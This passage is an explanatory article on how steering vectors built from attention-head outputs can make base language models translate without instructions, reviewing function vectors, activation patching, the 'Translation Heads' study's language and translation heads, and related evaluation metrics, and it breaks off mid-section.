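# Task steering vectors as substitutes for instructions in language model translation

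## Prompts, activations and attention heads in translation

A task steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model generates text, so that it carries out a task its prompt never mentions. Translation is a convenient task for trying this because the model already learned its languages in training. The prompt only adds the request, which a few vectors might be able to replace.

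*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of prompt to study how base models, which are trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions, translate whole sentences. One sentence to translate from English into French might be "Soon after the outbreak of hostilities, Britain initiated a naval blockade of Germany". An instructed prompt starts with a line that names the task and the two languages, followed by the letter Q and the English sentence, then the letter A, where the model continues the text. A few-shot prompt instead starts with several example sentences in the same format, each with its French translation after the A. The paper's few-shot prompts usually held five examples and deliberately omitted the opening line, so that the model had to infer the task from the pairs alone. An instruction-free prompt contains only the sentence to be translated,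 in the same Q and A format.

Nothing in the instruction-free prompt tells a base model to translate. A line after Q could be a claim from a quiz, and an English answer would be a reasonable continuation. The prompt leaves out the target language and the requirement that the output keep the meaning of the source. The instructed prompt includes the name of the language, and the word "translate" covers the requirement to keep the meaning. The few-shot prompt conveys both only through examples.

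Lasnier and colleagues proposed this split as a hypothesis about what translation requires, and their outputs show that a model can meet one requirement but not the other. When they supplied only the information about meaning to Gemma-3-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, it translated some English sentences accurately into Chinese instead of French. It answered the blockade sentence with "Vrai", French for "True", when they supplied only the information about language.

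### Inside the model

These models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. The vector starts out representing only that token. It then passes through a stack of layers, where attention heads and feed-forward blocks compute updates from the stream and add them to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token. A researcher can add a vector to the stream in the same way that the attention heads and feed-forward blocks add their updates.

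Only the attention heads move information between positions, because the feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Each layer has many heads in parallel, and each head weighs the earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current position. Whatever the model takes from the word "French" in an instruction, or from five French example sentences, must therefore pass through attention heads to reach the position where the model is generating text. This makes the heads a sensible place to look for a representation of the request.

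One more piece of machinery matters later. A head computes its result in a smaller space than the residual stream, and a matrix, the output projection, brings the result up to the stream's width. The usual description joins the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. *Transformer Circuits*, a blog post on Anthropic's mathematical account of the architecture, gives the equivalent view in which every head adds its own result separately. If x is the residual stream, hᵢ the raw result of head i and Wᵢ that head's slice of the matrix, then the heads of one layer change the stream as follows (leaving out the rescaling steps that models apply along the way):

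x → x + h₁W₁ + h₂W₂ + … + hₙWₙ

Because this is a sum, a researcher can average one term over many prompts and add it to a different run or delete it from one. The averaged hᵢ must be multiplied by Wᵢ before it is added to the stream, because until then it has the wrong number of dimensions.

### Patching, steering and ablation

In activation patching, a researcher saves a component's activation while the model runs on one prompt, then substitutes it for that component's activation while the model runs on another. The change in the output shows how much of the difference between the two prompts that component carries, so the choice of prompts determines what the method can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre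 is in" identifies the components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the original prompt identifies where the model stores the language, but may miss the components that recall the fact. Lasnier and colleagues choose prompts in the same way to look for the two requirements of translation one at a time.

Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream x during generation, giving x + αv, where the amplification factor α sets the strength. This tests whether the vector can produce a behaviour without an instruction for it in the prompt. A function vector, one earlier type of steering vector, is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on few-shot prompts.

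Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to an average to test whether the behaviour survives without that component's contribution. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying reward models, warns that zeroing can push activations outside the range a model normally works in, so some of the damage may come from these unusual activations. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Lasnier and colleagues set heads to zero and compare the damage with that from zeroing randomly chosen heads. This comparison controls well for the general loss of capacity but less well for unusual activations, because zeroing a head whose output is usually large causes a bigger change than zeroing one whose output is usually small.

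### Measuring the translations

The test sentences come from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in more than 200 languages. Lasnier and colleagues used its development set of 997 sentences to find heads and build vectors, and kept a separate set of 1,012 for evaluation. They covered twenty directions, from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof, and from each of those into English. Because every sentence exists in every language, a researcher can swap the French side of an example for a correct Spanish one and change only the language.

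BLEU compares the model's output with a human reference translation by counting shared runs of tokens:

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼

Here pₙ is the share of the output's runs of n tokens that also occur in the reference, and b is a penalty for output that is too short. Lasnier and colleagues use pieces of words as tokens, which also works for languages that put no spaces between words. The French reference for the blockade sentence ends in "un blocus naval contre l'Allemagne", and a version with "de" in place of "contre" loses only the runs that contain that word. A freer translation loses far more, even when a French reader would be happy with it. Gemma-3-12B with five examples in the prompt averaged 37.5 BLEU over the twenty directions, while the smallest Gemma-3 model, with 270 million parameters, averaged about 12.

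MetricX-24 is a learned score, so it should penalise paraphrase less. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, trained a multilingual language model to predict human ratings of translations, first on ratings mostly from non-experts and then on a mixture that gave most weight to professional annotations of errors. Scores run from 0 to 25, and lower is better. The training data included artificial failures with fixed labels, such as 1 for a missing full stop and 25 for a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. Gemma-3-12B with five examples averaged 4.1, and the 270-million-parameter model averaged 13.6.

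Target-language accuracy is the share of outputs in the requested language. FastText, a small text classifier, labels the language of each output.

The measures can disagree badly about a good translation in the wrong language. One of the test sentences reports that a speaker "did not set a figure for the cuts" and said they would depend on China's economic output. The target was French, and Gemma-3-12B, in the partly steered condition described above, produced an accurate Chinese version. BLEU for that output is close to zero, because Chinese characters do not match French words. Target-language accuracy counts a miss, and would count the same miss if the Chinese were nonsense. ("Vrai", on the other hand, counts as a hit.)

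It is harder to predict how MetricX-24 would score such a sentence. Its inputs are the source, the output and the reference, which all mean the same thing here, and it has no separate field for the requested language. The artificial failures that Juraska and colleagues used to train it also include no wrong-language case. The closest direct evidence is for its successor, MetricX-25. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested that metric on Japanese sentences to be translated into Chinese, with one output entirely in English and another that mixed English and Chinese. MetricX-25 scored the English output higher in 16 of 18 cases. This is a small test of a newer metric with a different underlying model, and it compares two bad outputs, so it does not show that a wrong-language translation gets a good score. Still, it is a reason to read any MetricX figure alongside target-language accuracy.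 Knowles and colleagues also found that MetricX-25 had trouble ranking the very worst translation systems. If MetricX-24 shares this weakness, that matters for ablation, which can leave a model producing very bad text.

### Sufficient and necessary

Lasnier and colleagues claim that the attention heads they identify are sufficient to induce translation and necessary for it. Adding the heads' vectors makes the model translate without being asked, and removing the heads ruins translation even when the prompt asks for it. The heads are sufficient only with the rest of the model in place, because their vectors don't contain knowledge such as French grammar.

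Showing that an activation is sufficient does not show that it is necessary, or vice versa, so each claim needs its own evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit in which component C becomes active when either A or B does. Activating A is enough to activate C, but removing A changes nothing as long as B still works, so A is sufficient but not necessary. Researchers have found similar redundancy in real models, where backup heads take over when the head that normally does a job is ablated. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, also notes that redundancy can make an activation sufficient but unnecessary.

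Now suppose C needs both A and B. Removing A breaks the circuit, but supplying A alone achieves nothing, so A is necessary but not sufficient. A component can also be necessary for translation because the model needs it to write any coherent text. Removing it then destroys translation along with everything else, so the failed translation is little evidence of what the component is for.

A subtler problem with the sufficiency claim is that even very good translation by a steered model leaves open how much the attention head itself contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring only the neuron's activation is enough to produce "Prize", even though the head is part of the mechanism, because the saved activation already includes the head's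 contribution. An attention head's average output on few-shot prompts similarly reflects whatever earlier layers have extracted from the examples, and adding it to another run carries that information into the new run.

The prompts also differ between the tests. Lasnier and colleagues identify heads and average their outputs on few-shot prompts, steer under the instruction-free prompt, and ablate under the instructed one. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results hold only for the kind of prompt that produced them. A model that gets "French" from an instruction may or may not use the same heads as one that infers French from five examples, so this needs to be tested.

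Lasnier and colleagues report that a steered Gemma-3-12B translates about as well as an instructed one. The vector might replace the instruction only in its effect on the output. The two would then produce similar French sentences by different routes, and the scores would be similar because they depend only on the text. A stronger possibility is that the vector also replaces the instruction in the computation, by supplying roughly what the instruction would have led those same attention heads to write into the residual stream. If so, removing the heads from an instructed model should ruin its translations but do much less harm to tasks unrelated to translation.

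## Extracting a task vector from example translations

Researchers first tried to replace example translations with a vector in single-word translation. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tested base models from 2021 to 2023, all far weaker than current ones, on more than 40 simple tasks, including translating an English word into French. A few-shot prompt for this task held ten word pairs in the Q and A format described above, then a new English word and a final A, without naming the task.

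Whatever the model infers from the pairs must be present in its activations at that final position, where it is about to answer. The simplest way to extract it is to average the whole residual stream there over many few-shot prompts, then add the average to a prompt with no examples. Todd and colleagues tried this for antonyms on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With the average added at layer 12, GPT-J gave the right antonym for 24.3% of words in prompts without examples. This showed that the stream contains the task in some form. To get a stronger effect, they turned to the attention heads.

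### Scoring the heads

The method begins with intact few-shot prompts. Todd and colleagues ran the model on 100 of them per task, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token. If aᵢ(p) is the output of head i on prompt p, after the output projection, the average over N prompts is

āᵢ = (1/N) Σₚ aᵢ(p)

The words differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging should remove most of what is specific to any one prompt and keep what the prompts share.

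Next comes a corrupted prompt, in which the same kind of word pairs appear with their answers shuffled. "Cat" might stand next to "maison" (house) and "house" next to "rouge" (red). The model can no longer work out a rule from the pairs, and the probability it gives to the right answer y for the new word goes down. The researchers then run the shuffled prompt p̃ again with a single change, replacing the output of head i with its average from the intact prompts. The causal indirect effect (CIE) of the head is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer:

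CIEᵢ(p̃) = P(y | p̃, aᵢ replaced by āᵢ) − P(y | p̃)

This is activation patching, with an average in place of the activation from a single run. Todd and colleagues repeated it for every head on 25 shuffled prompts per task and averaged the results, first over the prompts and then over the tasks. They ranked the heads by this average indirect effect. Even the best head in GPT-J had an effect of about 0.053, meaning that patching it raised the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points on average.

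The last step is to combine the top heads. The function vector v for a task is the sum of their average outputs on that task's intact prompts, and it goes into the stream x at one layer:

v = Σ āᵢ, over the selected heads i

x → x + v

The sum covered 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers usually added the vector about a third of the way through the layers, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. Some of the selected heads are in later layers, so the vector adds their output earlier than the model would normally compute it. This can work because neighbouring layers use the residual stream in similar ways.

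### A small example

Suppose a model has only three heads and a residual stream of three numbers, and the only task is translating English to French. All the figures in this example are invented. The first shuffled prompt ends with "dog" and the second with "milk", so the right answers are "chien" and "lait".

| Invented figures | No replacement | Head 1 replaced | Head 2 replaced | Head 3 replaced |
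|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "chien" | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Probability of "lait" | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Average indirect effect | – | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Head 1 scores 0.05, the average of the 0.06 and 0.04 that its replacement added on the two prompts. Head 2 helped slightly on one prompt and hurt slightly on the other, so we drop it if we keep only the best two heads. Suppose the average output on intact prompts is (2, 0, 1) for head 1 and (0, −1, 1) for head 3. The function vector is their sum, (2, −1, 2). The model now gets a prompt with only the word "book", and its stream at the last token is (1, 3, 0). Adding the vector gives (3, 2, 2), which the remaining layers turn into "livre" if the vector works.

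The shuffled prompts in this example no longer match each English word with its translation, but they still have French words after every A, so they still show the language of the answers. Shuffled examples also help the model more than an empty prompt does. Over six representative tasks, GPT-J answered 39.1% of queries correctly after shuffled examples and 5.5% with no examples. A head that carried only the information that the answers are in French would therefore add little when patched in, and would get a low score. The top heads may still carry the language, since at the last token they attend mostly to the answers in the examples, which are the French words.

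The ranking is also not specific to translation. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues averaged it over 18 tasks, including capital cities and past tenses, and used the same ten heads for all of them, so only the heads' average outputs differ from task to task.

### How well the vectors translated words

With the English–French vector and no examples, GPT-J translated 44.7% of the test words correctly. The test was lenient because Todd and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its first token was correct, and left out words that GPT-J could not translate even with ten examples. With those words excluded, the 44.7% is roughly the share of the model's few-shot ability that the vector recovered. Including such words changed the results little. The corresponding figures for other tasks were 83.2% for capital cities and 19.7% for past tenses.

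The vector also made GPT-J more likely to give the French word when completing an ordinary English sentence, such as one that begins "The word 'sky' means". On each of five sentence templates, GPT-J gave the correct French word at most 0.3% of the time without the vector. With it, accuracy ranged from 19.0% to 51.2%.

Todd and colleagues plotted English–French accuracy for the larger models but did not give exact numbers. They described accuracy as low in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and the largest Llama 2, but still far higher than without the vector. They did give exact numbers for averages over six tasks, including English–French, and for a harder version of the translation task, in which the model sees a list of words and must translate the last one.

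| Model | Six tasks, no vector | Six tasks, with vector | Last word of a list into French, ten examples | Last word of a list into French, vector only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 16% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | – | – |
| Llama 2 (13B) | – | – | 75% | 32% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 84% | 13% |

With function vectors, the largest of the three models had the best average result but the worst result on list translation, even though it was the best at that task when given examples. Function vectors improved with scale on many tasks, but translation seems to have been an exception.

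Accuracy somewhat understates the vector's effect. GPT-J mistranslated "wolf", but the token whose probability rose most was "lou", the start of the correct word, "loup". For "advertisement", the test expected "publicité", but the vector raised the probability of tokens that begin "annonce", which is also a good translation.

These increases depend on the English word, so the vector itself can't contain them. When Todd and colleagues converted the English–French vector directly into token probabilities, they got fragments such as "masc" and "embr". Adding the vector in roughly the last third of the layers had almost no effect, whereas a vector that simply made French words more likely should work there too. They concluded that the vector triggers a computation in later layers that finds the word.

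The vector was made from word pairs but sometimes affected whole sentences, though the model could switch to French without translating. GPT-J with the vector completed "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for" with "lien", then continued with a French translation of the completed sentence. In another case, it correctly translated "knight" as "chevalier" but followed it with a French sentence about reading a book and being a knight, which didn't translate anything in the prompt.

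### Other ways to extract a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found much the same phenomenon at about the same time, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They took their task vectors from the residual stream at the last token of a few-shot prompt, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes, so they did not need to select attention heads.

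Todd and colleagues compared function vectors with their own whole-stream average on GPT-J. With no examples in the prompt, function vectors scored 57.5% over the six tasks and the whole-stream average scored 9.5%. With shuffled examples in the prompt, the gap narrowed, and the scores were 90.8% and 79.5%. Selecting heads clearly helped on these tasks, but the comparison did not directly test the method of Hendel and colleagues, who used other models and tasks.

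*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compares function vectors with in-context vectors, mostly on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. To make an in-context vector, a researcher collects pairs of texts, one with the desired behaviour and one without, and extracts a direction from the differences between the activations they produce. This method does not single out individual attention heads. The researcher then adds the vector at every layer and token position, whereas a function vector is added at only one layer.

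Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on all four word tasks. On capitalisation, for example, the model scored 28.8% with no vector and 97.1% with a function vector. With in-context vectors it scored 25.9% or 66.5%, depending only on the format of the text pairs used to make them. In-context vectors did better when the task was to give a negative review a positive tone. In one set of runs, the model succeeded 23.8% of the time with no vector, 15.4% with a function vector and 86.5% with an in-context vector. However, the in-context vector also made the text noticeably more repetitive.

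Brumley and colleagues also found that function vectors worked best on tasks where the top heads had large causal indirect effects. Summing the outputs of a few heads captures a task that only those heads carry, but misses most of a task that is spread more widely. They did not test translation, and it isn't obvious which group sentence translation would belong to, because it demands precision, as the word tasks do, but also requires the model to keep to the task for dozens of tokens. They also observed that trying to change a function vector's strength, or adding one at more than two layers, led to incoherent text, which is relevant to longer outputs.

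### The first attempt at sentences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, applied the method of Todd and colleagues to whole sentences. They tested the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on news-translation test sets, translating German and Chinese to and from English. They aimed to fix prompted translation, not to replace the prompt. Every prompt put "English:" before the source sentence and, for instance, "German:" after it, so even a prompt without examples named both languages.

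Without examples, the model still often answered in the wrong language. This happened in 45% of English–German cases and 33% of English–Chinese ones, but in under 5% of cases when the target was English. The English–German outputs scored 12.6 BLEU overall, while those with neither this error nor repetition, the other error under study, scored 21.9. Repetition, where the model repeats the same string until it hits the length limit, was rare, occurring in at most 1.5% of outputs when the prompt held one example.

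To build their vectors, Wang and colleagues used prompts with ten example sentences and shuffled the translations among them. For each head they measured the change in the probability of the reference translation. This measure is less natural for sentences than for words, because a sentence has many good translations besides the reference. They summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads and added the result at layer 11.

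These plain vectors greatly reduced the number of answers in the wrong language, but they often damaged the translations. Repetition also increased sharply when the prompt held one example, to about 8% of English–German outputs. Wang and colleagues suspected that some of the selected heads had little to do with the errors, so they kept only the twelve that ranked in the top 100 for all four directions and summed those. They then divided the sum into twelve equal parts and added one part at each head, rather than adding the whole sum at one layer. They used this refined version only to reduce wrong-language errors. To reduce repetition, they switched off a few units in the feed-forward blocks.

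The table shows the results for prompts without examples, alongside those for the unsteered model with five examples. Wang and colleagues reported the changes as percentages, so the steered and five-example figures come from applying those percentages to the unsteered scores without examples.

| | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language, no vector | 45.2% | 32.7% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
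| Wrong language, plain vector | 3.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Wrong language, refined vector | 6.3% | 9.8% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| BLEU, no vector | 12.6 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 35.3 |
| BLEU, plain vector | 12.5 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 23.4 |
| BLEU, refined vector | 22.3 | 20.4 | 14.7 | 35.2 |
| BLEU, five examples, no vector | 25.4 | 28.9 | 19.3 | 37.1 |

For English–German, the plain vector removed nearly all the wrong-language answers, which should have raised BLEU a great deal, but BLEU did not change. Either the new German sentences were poor or the vector made worse some translations that had been fine. For translation into English, there were few language errors to fix, so the damage shows up directly as a loss of about a third of the BLEU score.

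The refined vector did much less harm. It closed about three quarters of the gap between the prompt with no examples and the one with five for English–German, and about a third for English–Chinese. It also removed between 53% and 80% of the language errors for four of five other wordings of the English–Chinese prompt. The fifth was "What is the Chinese translation of the sentence", followed by the sentence. Llama 2 answered this in the wrong language 99% of the time, and the vector removed only about 9% of those errors.

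On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the plain vector no longer helped with English–German translation, and language errors rose slightly. The refined vector reduced these errors from 14.7% to 2.7% of outputs and raised BLEU from 23.6 to 26.6.

Lasnier and colleagues characterise these vectors as having reduced language errors without improving translation quality. For the plain vectors on the 7-billion-parameter model this is right in three directions out of four, and even generous for the two into English. It does not fit English–Chinese, where BLEU rose by 18%, and it does not fit the refined vectors when the source was English. Those also raised COMET, a learned quality score on which higher is better, by 16% for German and 9% for Chinese. (Anyone who checks the original should know that one table in its main text is labelled Chinese–English, but the percentages in its part on prompts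 without examples are those for English–German.)

Lasnier and colleagues could still be right on a narrower reading. With the refined vector, English–German translation scored 22.3 BLEU over all outputs, almost the same as the unsteered model's 21.9 on its error-free outputs. This is about the score to expect if the vector only turned wrong-language answers into German of ordinary quality. Testing this explanation would require separately scoring the sentences that were already in German before steering, but Wang and colleagues broke BLEU down by error type only for the unsteered model.

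## Finding the attention heads used in sentence translation

Todd et al. and Wang et al. searched for attention heads by shuffling the answers in the prompt's examples, but shuffled answers still reveal the target language. Lasnier et al. instead ran two searches, one for each requirement of translation, and corrupted the prompt differently in each.

### Two corrupted prompts

Both searches start from the same clean prompt, a few-shot prompt with five correct examples. For the language corruption, the researchers swapped the translations for equally correct ones in a mixture of other languages. For the translation corruption, they swapped each translation for a random sentence in the right language. With two invented examples in place of five, the answers in an English–French prompt might look like this:

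| Source sentence | Clean prompt | Language corruption | Translation corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is closed today. | Le musée est fermé aujourd'hui. | El museo está cerrado hoy. | Ma sœur habite à Lyon. |
| She bought two tickets. | Elle a acheté deux billets. | Ela comprou dois bilhetes. | Le train part à midi. |

The sentence to be translated is the same in all three prompts. After the language corruption, the examples still show that an answer should mean the same as its source, but no longer show that it should be in French. After the translation corruption, every answer is in French but unrelated to its source.

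The researchers then patch one head at a time from the clean prompt into a corrupted one and measure how much more probable the right French token becomes. In the language search, the two prompts differ only in the language of the example answers, so a head that raises the probability must carry information about the target language. Lasnier and colleagues call the heads with the largest effects language heads. In the other search, the prompts differ only in whether the answers match their sources, and the heads with the largest effects are the translation heads.

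To build the prompts, Lasnier and colleagues shuffled the sentence pairs and divided them into groups of six, with five as examples and one to translate. The 997 development sentences make 166 groups for each direction. No sentence appears in two groups, so an average effect is unlikely to come from a few odd examples.

The corrupted examples leave out information about the task and also point the model towards a different one. Five unrelated French answers are evidence that the next answer should be unrelated too. When the researchers patch a single head, all the others still process the misleading examples, and the patched head has to outweigh them. The measured effect of one head may therefore be smaller than its effect would be in a prompt with no information about the task.

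### Which token to test

When the answer is a single word, a researcher can measure the probability of its first token, which usually identifies the word. A sentence has dozens of tokens, and many of them are poor choices for this measurement. For example, the French reference for one FLORES-200 sentence begins "Avant les Simpsons, Simon avait travaillé" ("Before The Simpsons, Simon had worked"). The name "Simon" would be the same in Spanish, so its probability is weak evidence of whether a head carries the target language. With the translation corruption, the first token can also be a poor choice. Many French sentences begin with "Le" or "Il", so even a prompt full of unrelated French answers can make the right first token fairly likely.

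The text before the tested token also matters. To test a token in the middle of a sentence, the researchers give the model the prompt followed by the reference translation up to that token. The French words just before the token let the model continue in French, whatever language the examples were in. With enough of the reference, the model may also be able to infer that the answer is a translation.

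Lasnier and colleagues choose the token by comparing the model's predictions after the clean and the corrupted prompt. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. Let Cᵢ(w) be the probability of token w after the clean prompt and the first i tokens of the reference, and let Kᵢ(w) be the same probability after the corrupted prompt. The divergence at that position, summed over every token w in the vocabulary, is

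Dᵢ = Σ Cᵢ(w) × ln( Cᵢ(w) / Kᵢ(w) )

The researchers select the position where Dᵢ is largest, which is where the corruption changes the model's prediction most. A head that carries the missing information therefore has the most to restore there. The selected position can differ between sentences and between the two corruptions.

If t is the reference token that comes next at the selected position, the effect of head h is

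Δ(h) = ln K(t | head h patched) − ln K(t)

Unlike the causal indirect effect of Todd and colleagues, this measure uses the logarithm of the probability. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.003 therefore counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.3, although the plain differences are 0.002 and 0.2. The logarithm suits sentences because the reference token may be unlikely even after the clean prompt.

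Choosing a position also takes little compute, because one run on each prompt gives the model's predictions at every position in the reference. Patching needs a separate run for each head, and repeating it at every token would multiply the work by the length of the sentences.

### A three-token example

Suppose the sentence to translate is "The cat is asleep" and the reference translation has three tokens, "Le", "chat" and "dort". In this invented model, only three tokens are possible at each position. The table lists the probabilities for the clean prompt and the translation corruption, in the same order as the tokens.

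| Position | Possible tokens | Clean prompt | Translation corruption | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | Le, La, Un | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.03 |
| After "Le" | chat, roi, train | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.36 |
| After "Le chat" | dort, mange, est | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.58 |

The value for the middle row is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 1.66 − 0.16 − 0.14 = 1.36

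The first word of the answer, "Le", is nearly useless as a test because it is a likely opening for any French sentence. The rule selects the position after "Le" and the token "chat" ("cat"), because the best test is whether the model goes on to write about a cat. After the corrupted prompt, "chat" has a probability of 0.1 at that position.

The researchers then patch the heads. If one head's clean output raises the probability of "chat" from 0.1 to 0.3, that head scores ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.10. A head that raises it only to 0.11 scores about 0.10, and one that lowers it to 0.08 scores about −0.22. The researchers rank the heads by their average score over all the prompts.

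With the language corruption, the model would probably have to make a different choice for the same sentence, between French "Le", Spanish "El" and Portuguese "O" at the start of the answer. Once "Le" was in place, the rest would follow in French much more easily.

### The number of heads in the models

Lasnier and colleagues applied the method to eleven base models. Five were Gemma-3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and three were Qwen3 models from Alibaba with 0.6 to 4 billion. The other three were Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and the older Llama 2 with 7 billion. Including Llama 2 allowed a comparison with earlier work on that model.

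Gemma-3-12B is the only model for which Lasnier and colleagues show individual results for all twenty translation directions. For most of the other models, they show the average over the twenty directions and a few individual ones, all out of English. For Gemma-3-27B, they show only English–French and French–English.

They report the number of heads they use as a percentage of all the heads in a model, and they give the total for Gemma-3-12B as 1,024. That total appears to be wrong. A copy of the model's configuration on Hugging Face lists 48 layers with 16 attention heads each, which makes 768. Adding the 432 heads in the model's separate image encoder gives 1,200, which doesn't match either. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which works through the Gemma-3 architecture in detail, also gives 48 layers.

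The number 1,024 does match the head count of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers of 32 heads according to *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024). Lasnier and colleagues may have carried the number over from that model, but this is a guess.

The error does not affect the findings, but it changes how many heads each percentage represents. One percent of the heads in Gemma-3-12B is about 8, not 10, and five percent is about 38, not 51. The 4-billion-parameter version, on which the researchers ran several of their checks, has 34 layers. The Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* gives 8 heads per layer, for a total of 272, so one percent is only about 3 heads.

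### A few heads, mostly the same ones

About 5 to 10 heads stood out for each corruption, around 1% of all heads in Gemma-3-12B, and most of the rest had effects close to zero. In the Qwen3 models, a single head stood out as the language head across French, Chinese and Arabic, and the Llama 3.2 models behaved similarly.

The same heads kept appearing across translation directions. A single language head can work for every language by copying information about the language of the example answers to the current position, so its output differs between French and Chinese prompts. Todd and colleagues similarly used a single set of heads for all their tasks.

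All twenty directions include English, so the consistency has been shown only across the other language and the direction of translation. Lasnier and colleagues did not search for heads in pairs such as French–Chinese. The language heads are probably not entirely different there, but a head could matter more when the model translates out of English than when it translates between two other languages.

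The language heads and the translation heads were mostly different from each other. Lasnier and colleagues compared the top 5% of each kind with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both groups by the number in at least one of them:

J = (heads in both groups) / (heads in either group)

The index is 0 for groups with nothing in common and 1 for identical groups. It was 0.13 for Gemma-3-12B and typically below 0.2 across all the models and directions.

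With 38 heads in each group, an index of 0.13 corresponds to about 9 shared heads out of 67 different ones. Almost a quarter of the top language heads are therefore also top translation heads. Two random groups of 38 from the 768 heads would share only about 2. The two groups are mostly different, but they overlap several times more than they would by chance.

Some overlap is expected if certain heads attend to the example answers in general and pass on both their language and their relation to the source. The top 5% also includes many heads beyond the 5 to 10 that stand out, and these have small effects and a less certain ranking. Comparing only the strongest heads would test the split more sharply and better match the later steering experiments, since the main ones use 1% of each kind.

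(One sentence in the paper's appendix states that language heads and translation heads "largely overlap". In context this seems to mean that each kind overlaps with itself across directions, because the Jaccard indices rule out the other reading.)

### Small models and weak languages

The search gave noisier results in small models. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma-3, many more heads had sizeable effects, and several had negative ones, particularly after the translation corruption. The smallest Qwen3 model showed the same pattern. As the models got larger, the negative effects largely disappeared and a few strongly positive heads remained.

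Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether the heads with negative effects have a real function. They suggest that small models distinguish poorly between the clean and corrupted prompts, especially when all the answers are in the same language. This is plausible because a model must have some ability to translate to detect that the French sentences in the corrupted prompt do not match their sources. A model without this ability makes similar predictions after both prompts, which leaves little difference for patching to restore.

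The separation between the two kinds of head is also doubtful in the smallest Gemma model. Lasnier and colleagues converted the average outputs of its top translation head and top language head into tokens, and the two lists were nearly the same in all five translation directions they examined. Either one head led both rankings or two heads had almost the same output. The model's Jaccard indices are low too, but an index over the top 5% of heads doesn't measure whether the leading heads have different functions.

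Even in a large model, the signal's strength depended on the language. For Wolof, which has little text in the training data, the effects in Gemma-3-12B were positive but smaller in both directions. The heads were still largely those found for French or Chinese. This suggests that the model processes a request for Wolof in the usual way but has learned less of the language to use in carrying it out.

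For Swahili, almost no head stood out in the Qwen3 models. These models struggle to write Swahili, and Lasnier and colleagues suspect that the models also fail to detect mismatched Swahili answers. The lack of prominent heads is therefore weak evidence about how Qwen3 would organise translation into Swahili if it could do it. Todd and colleagues avoided part of this problem by averaging only over prompts that the model answered correctly, though correctness is easier to judge for a word than for a sentence.

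The language heads had smaller effects when English was the target, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the amount of English in Gemma's training data. A model that tends to write English anyway does only slightly worse when the examples stop indicating English, so patching has less to restore. The ranking of language heads is therefore probably less reliable for the ten directions into English than for the ten out of it.

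### How many examples the search needs

Lasnier and colleagues repeated the search for English–French in Gemma-3-12B with different numbers of examples in the prompt. One example was enough to find largely the same heads as five, and using twenty changed the results little. With no examples, all the effects were low, as expected, because there was nothing to corrupt.

Five example answers in a mixture of languages leave the target language unclear, while a single answer in Spanish suggests that the target is Spanish. The search found largely the same heads with one example as with five, so it doesn't seem to matter much whether the language corruption hides the target language or replaces it with another.

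### Whether the choice of token matters

The KL rule mattered less than you would expect from the argument for it. On English–French translation with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, Lasnier and colleagues compared it with three simpler choices: the first token, the token after the first two, and a random position in the reference.

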